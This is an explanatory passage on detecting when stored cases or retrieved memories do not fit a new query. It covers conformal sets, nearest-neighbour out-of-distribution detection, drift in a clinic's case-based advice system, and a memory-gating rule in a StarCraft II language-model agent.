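The program keeps every action whose p-value is above a chosen level ε. If the query and the calibration cases come from the same source, the right action is among the actions kept with a probability of at least 1 − ε, or 95 per cent when ε = 0.05. This guarantee is an average over many queries, so the rate may be much lower for an unusual group. The guarantee also does not apply when the query comes from a different source, which is the situation that matters here.

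The set can still usefully warn the doctor about an unfamiliar case if the measure of strangeness includes distance. Suppose the clinic measures s(Q, a) as the distance to the nearest stored patient with action a, and none of its 99 calibration patients scored above 8. The patient at (5, 28) scores 20 for going home and 23.3 for admission. Both p-values are 1/100, so the program rejects both actions and the set is empty. For a patient near the boundary between A and B, the set would probably contain both actions. The doctor could see whether the program lacks similar cases or has similar cases that disagree.

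### Detecting unfamiliar inputs by distance

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, apply a distance limit to embeddings. They scale each embedding z to length 1 and measure its distance to its k-th nearest training example:

r = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

The program flags an input as unfamiliar if r is above a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold so that the program accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, and they need no examples of unfamiliar inputs to do this.

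Scaling to length 1 was important to the results, but it would be a mistake with the clinic's raw readings. The patients at (5, 5) and (20, 20) would become the same point, because one set of readings is a multiple of the other.

Sun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains ten classes of small photographs, and tested it with five sets of unfamiliar images. At the 95 per cent setting, the detector wrongly accepted 29 per cent of these on average. A training method that pulls images of the same class together reduced this to 11 per cent. On four harder sets, the improved version wrongly accepted between 22 and 39 per cent, with the highest figure for CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like the training images.

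Even at the 11 per cent figure, the detector raises many false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 patients are unlike anyone on record. The detector would flag 89 of them and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary patients, so about 85 per cent of its warnings would be false.

Is an unfamiliar input also more likely to get a wrong answer? Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested this detector on networks that classify radar images. They trained the networks on simulated images with heavy noise added, then measured how many images of other kinds the detector flagged. The table gives the range across four networks with k = 1.

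| Images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1.3–1.6% | high |
| Simulated, without noise | 48.3–92.0% | high |
| Real, from similar angles | 15.8–32.1% | lower |
| Real, from a much steeper angle | 81.6–95.6% | lower |
| Ordinary photographs or random noise | 100% | no correct class |

The detector flagged far more of the noise-free simulated images than of the real ones from similar angles, although the networks classified the simulated images more accurately. The network with the most flags on the steep-angle images also classified them most accurately. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such detection cannot replace measuring performance.

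The experiments used one type of network and one kind of image, and few developers train on such noisy data, so the mismatch may be smaller elsewhere. The detector also caught every photograph and noise image, which is valuable. But the distinction it misses also matters at the clinic, where the patient at (5, 28) is unfamiliar but most doctors would find the decision easy.

### When the right action changes

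Sometimes patients look the same as before but need different treatment, as when the clinic's home-monitoring service made A's record a poor reason for admission. For the next patient at (5, 5), the distance to case A is still 1, and the trust score and credibility are also unchanged. No method that uses only the query and the stored cases can detect this kind of drift.

Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe work by Leake and Wilson that distinguishes two things that must stay stable for a CBR system: the link between problems and solutions, and the range of problems that arrive. A distance threshold can reveal a change in the range of problems, but the hospital needs new outcomes or corrections from staff to detect a change in the link.

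For example, the clinic could count how often doctors reject the program's recommendations. If they normally reject 10 per cent but have rejected 12 of the last 50, the probability of at least that many rejections by chance is about 0.3 per cent. The clinic should then check whether the rejections involve similar patients or cite the same old cases. This works only if doctors judge the advice independently. If they accept whatever the program recommends, the rejection rate will stay low even if the program's advice gets worse.

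The opposite mistake is to treat every change as harmful. Rainey and colleagues note that monitoring tools often compare new data with the training data without considering the model, although many changes in the data do not affect the model's performance. A clinic that starts to see more patients like E may get many alerts without making more mistakes.

### How agents decide whether an episode applies

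Language-model agents face the same problem when they retrieve an episode from a situation that only looks similar to the current one. Memento's stored cases helped even on unfamiliar sets of questions, but Lee and colleagues traced some agents' failures to valid lessons applied to the wrong task. An agent therefore needs a way to reject a retrieved episode that does not fit the current task.

Wu and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, describe EpicStar, an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Its memory holds 4,592 records from five games won by a simpler, rule-based program. Each record contains the time in the game, what the player could observe and the action taken. A gating rule decides between a stored action and a new one:

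1. The agent looks up records from the same moment in earlier games, ranks them by similarity and takes the action from the top record.
2. If enough time has passed since the language model last made suggestions, the model examines the current and recent situation and adds new actions to a queue.
3. If the top record's action is "do nothing", the queue contains an action and enough time has passed since the agent last used one, the agent takes the next action from the queue.
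4. Otherwise it carries out the stored action.

The rule never checks how similar the top record is. The ranking rescales the differences among the candidates to run from 0 to 1, so a record that is closest on both of the ranking's measures gets a perfect 0 even if it is a poor match. The clinic's program loses the distance in the same way when it divides by the total weight. Unless the stored action is "do nothing", the agent uses it, whatever the language model has suggested.

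The rule did help the agent win. With GPT-4o-mini, EpicStar won 12 of 40 games (30 per cent) at the harder of two difficulty levels, and 7 of 40 (17.5 per cent) when it relied on stored actions alone. Luck may explain part of the difference. EpicStar won only one game in eight against opponents that attacked early. Wu and Hu first presented the work at a 2025 workshop, and they used models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. A newer model might suggest better actions, but under this rule EpicStar would still use them only when the stored action was "do nothing".

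Wu and Hu warn that an agent like theirs may overfit to the opponent styles in its memory. They call for principled ways to "detect when a retrieved episode no longer applies" instead of relying only on their gating rule. They have not tested the agent with noisy or contradictory records in its memory.

*Validated retrieval*, which Simoudis and Miller proposed for CBR in 1990, may help. Each case is stored with a set of tests and their results. After finding a similar case, the program runs the same tests on the new problem and accepts the case only if every result matches. Before reusing its memory of refunding a cancelled order, an agent could check that the new order was also cancelled and that the same refund policy applies. A user can read these checks, unlike a similarity score between embeddings. Someone still has to choose the tests, and a case can pass them all but differ from the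 new problem in a way nobody anticipated.

### What the display should add

A list of similar patients shown to the clinic's doctor should include their distances and some indication of what counts as far. The program can estimate this from local density by comparing the query's distance to its nearest case with that case's distance to its own nearest neighbour. The table shows what the screen could display for the two patients.

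| | Patient at (5, 5) | Patient at (5, 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest case | A, distance 1 | C, distance 20 |
| That case's nearest neighbour | distance 2.2 | distance 3.6 |
| Weighted vote of three | admit, 55% | send home, 69% |
| Admitted although no sicker than this patient | A | A |
| Sent home although at least as ill | B and C | nobody |
| Result | refer: similar cases conflict | refer: no similar case |

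The program should be able to abstain, referring the patient to a doctor without recommending an action. When it should abstain depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with a referral. If a wrong decision is ten times as bad as a referral, the clinic should refer a patient whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10 per cent. But a vote share is a poor estimate of that chance for an unfamiliar patient. For example, if the program abstained whenever the winning share fell below 60 per cent, it would refer the patient at (5, 5) and send the one at (5, 28) home.

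The clinic therefore needs separate limits for distance and disagreement, and the screen should show the reason for each referral. If similar cases conflict, the doctor can look into why staff treated those patients differently. If no similar case exists, the three nearest records help little, and the screen should instead show case A as an a fortiori reason for admission. The clinic should also store the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome, because it has the fewest cases for patients like these.
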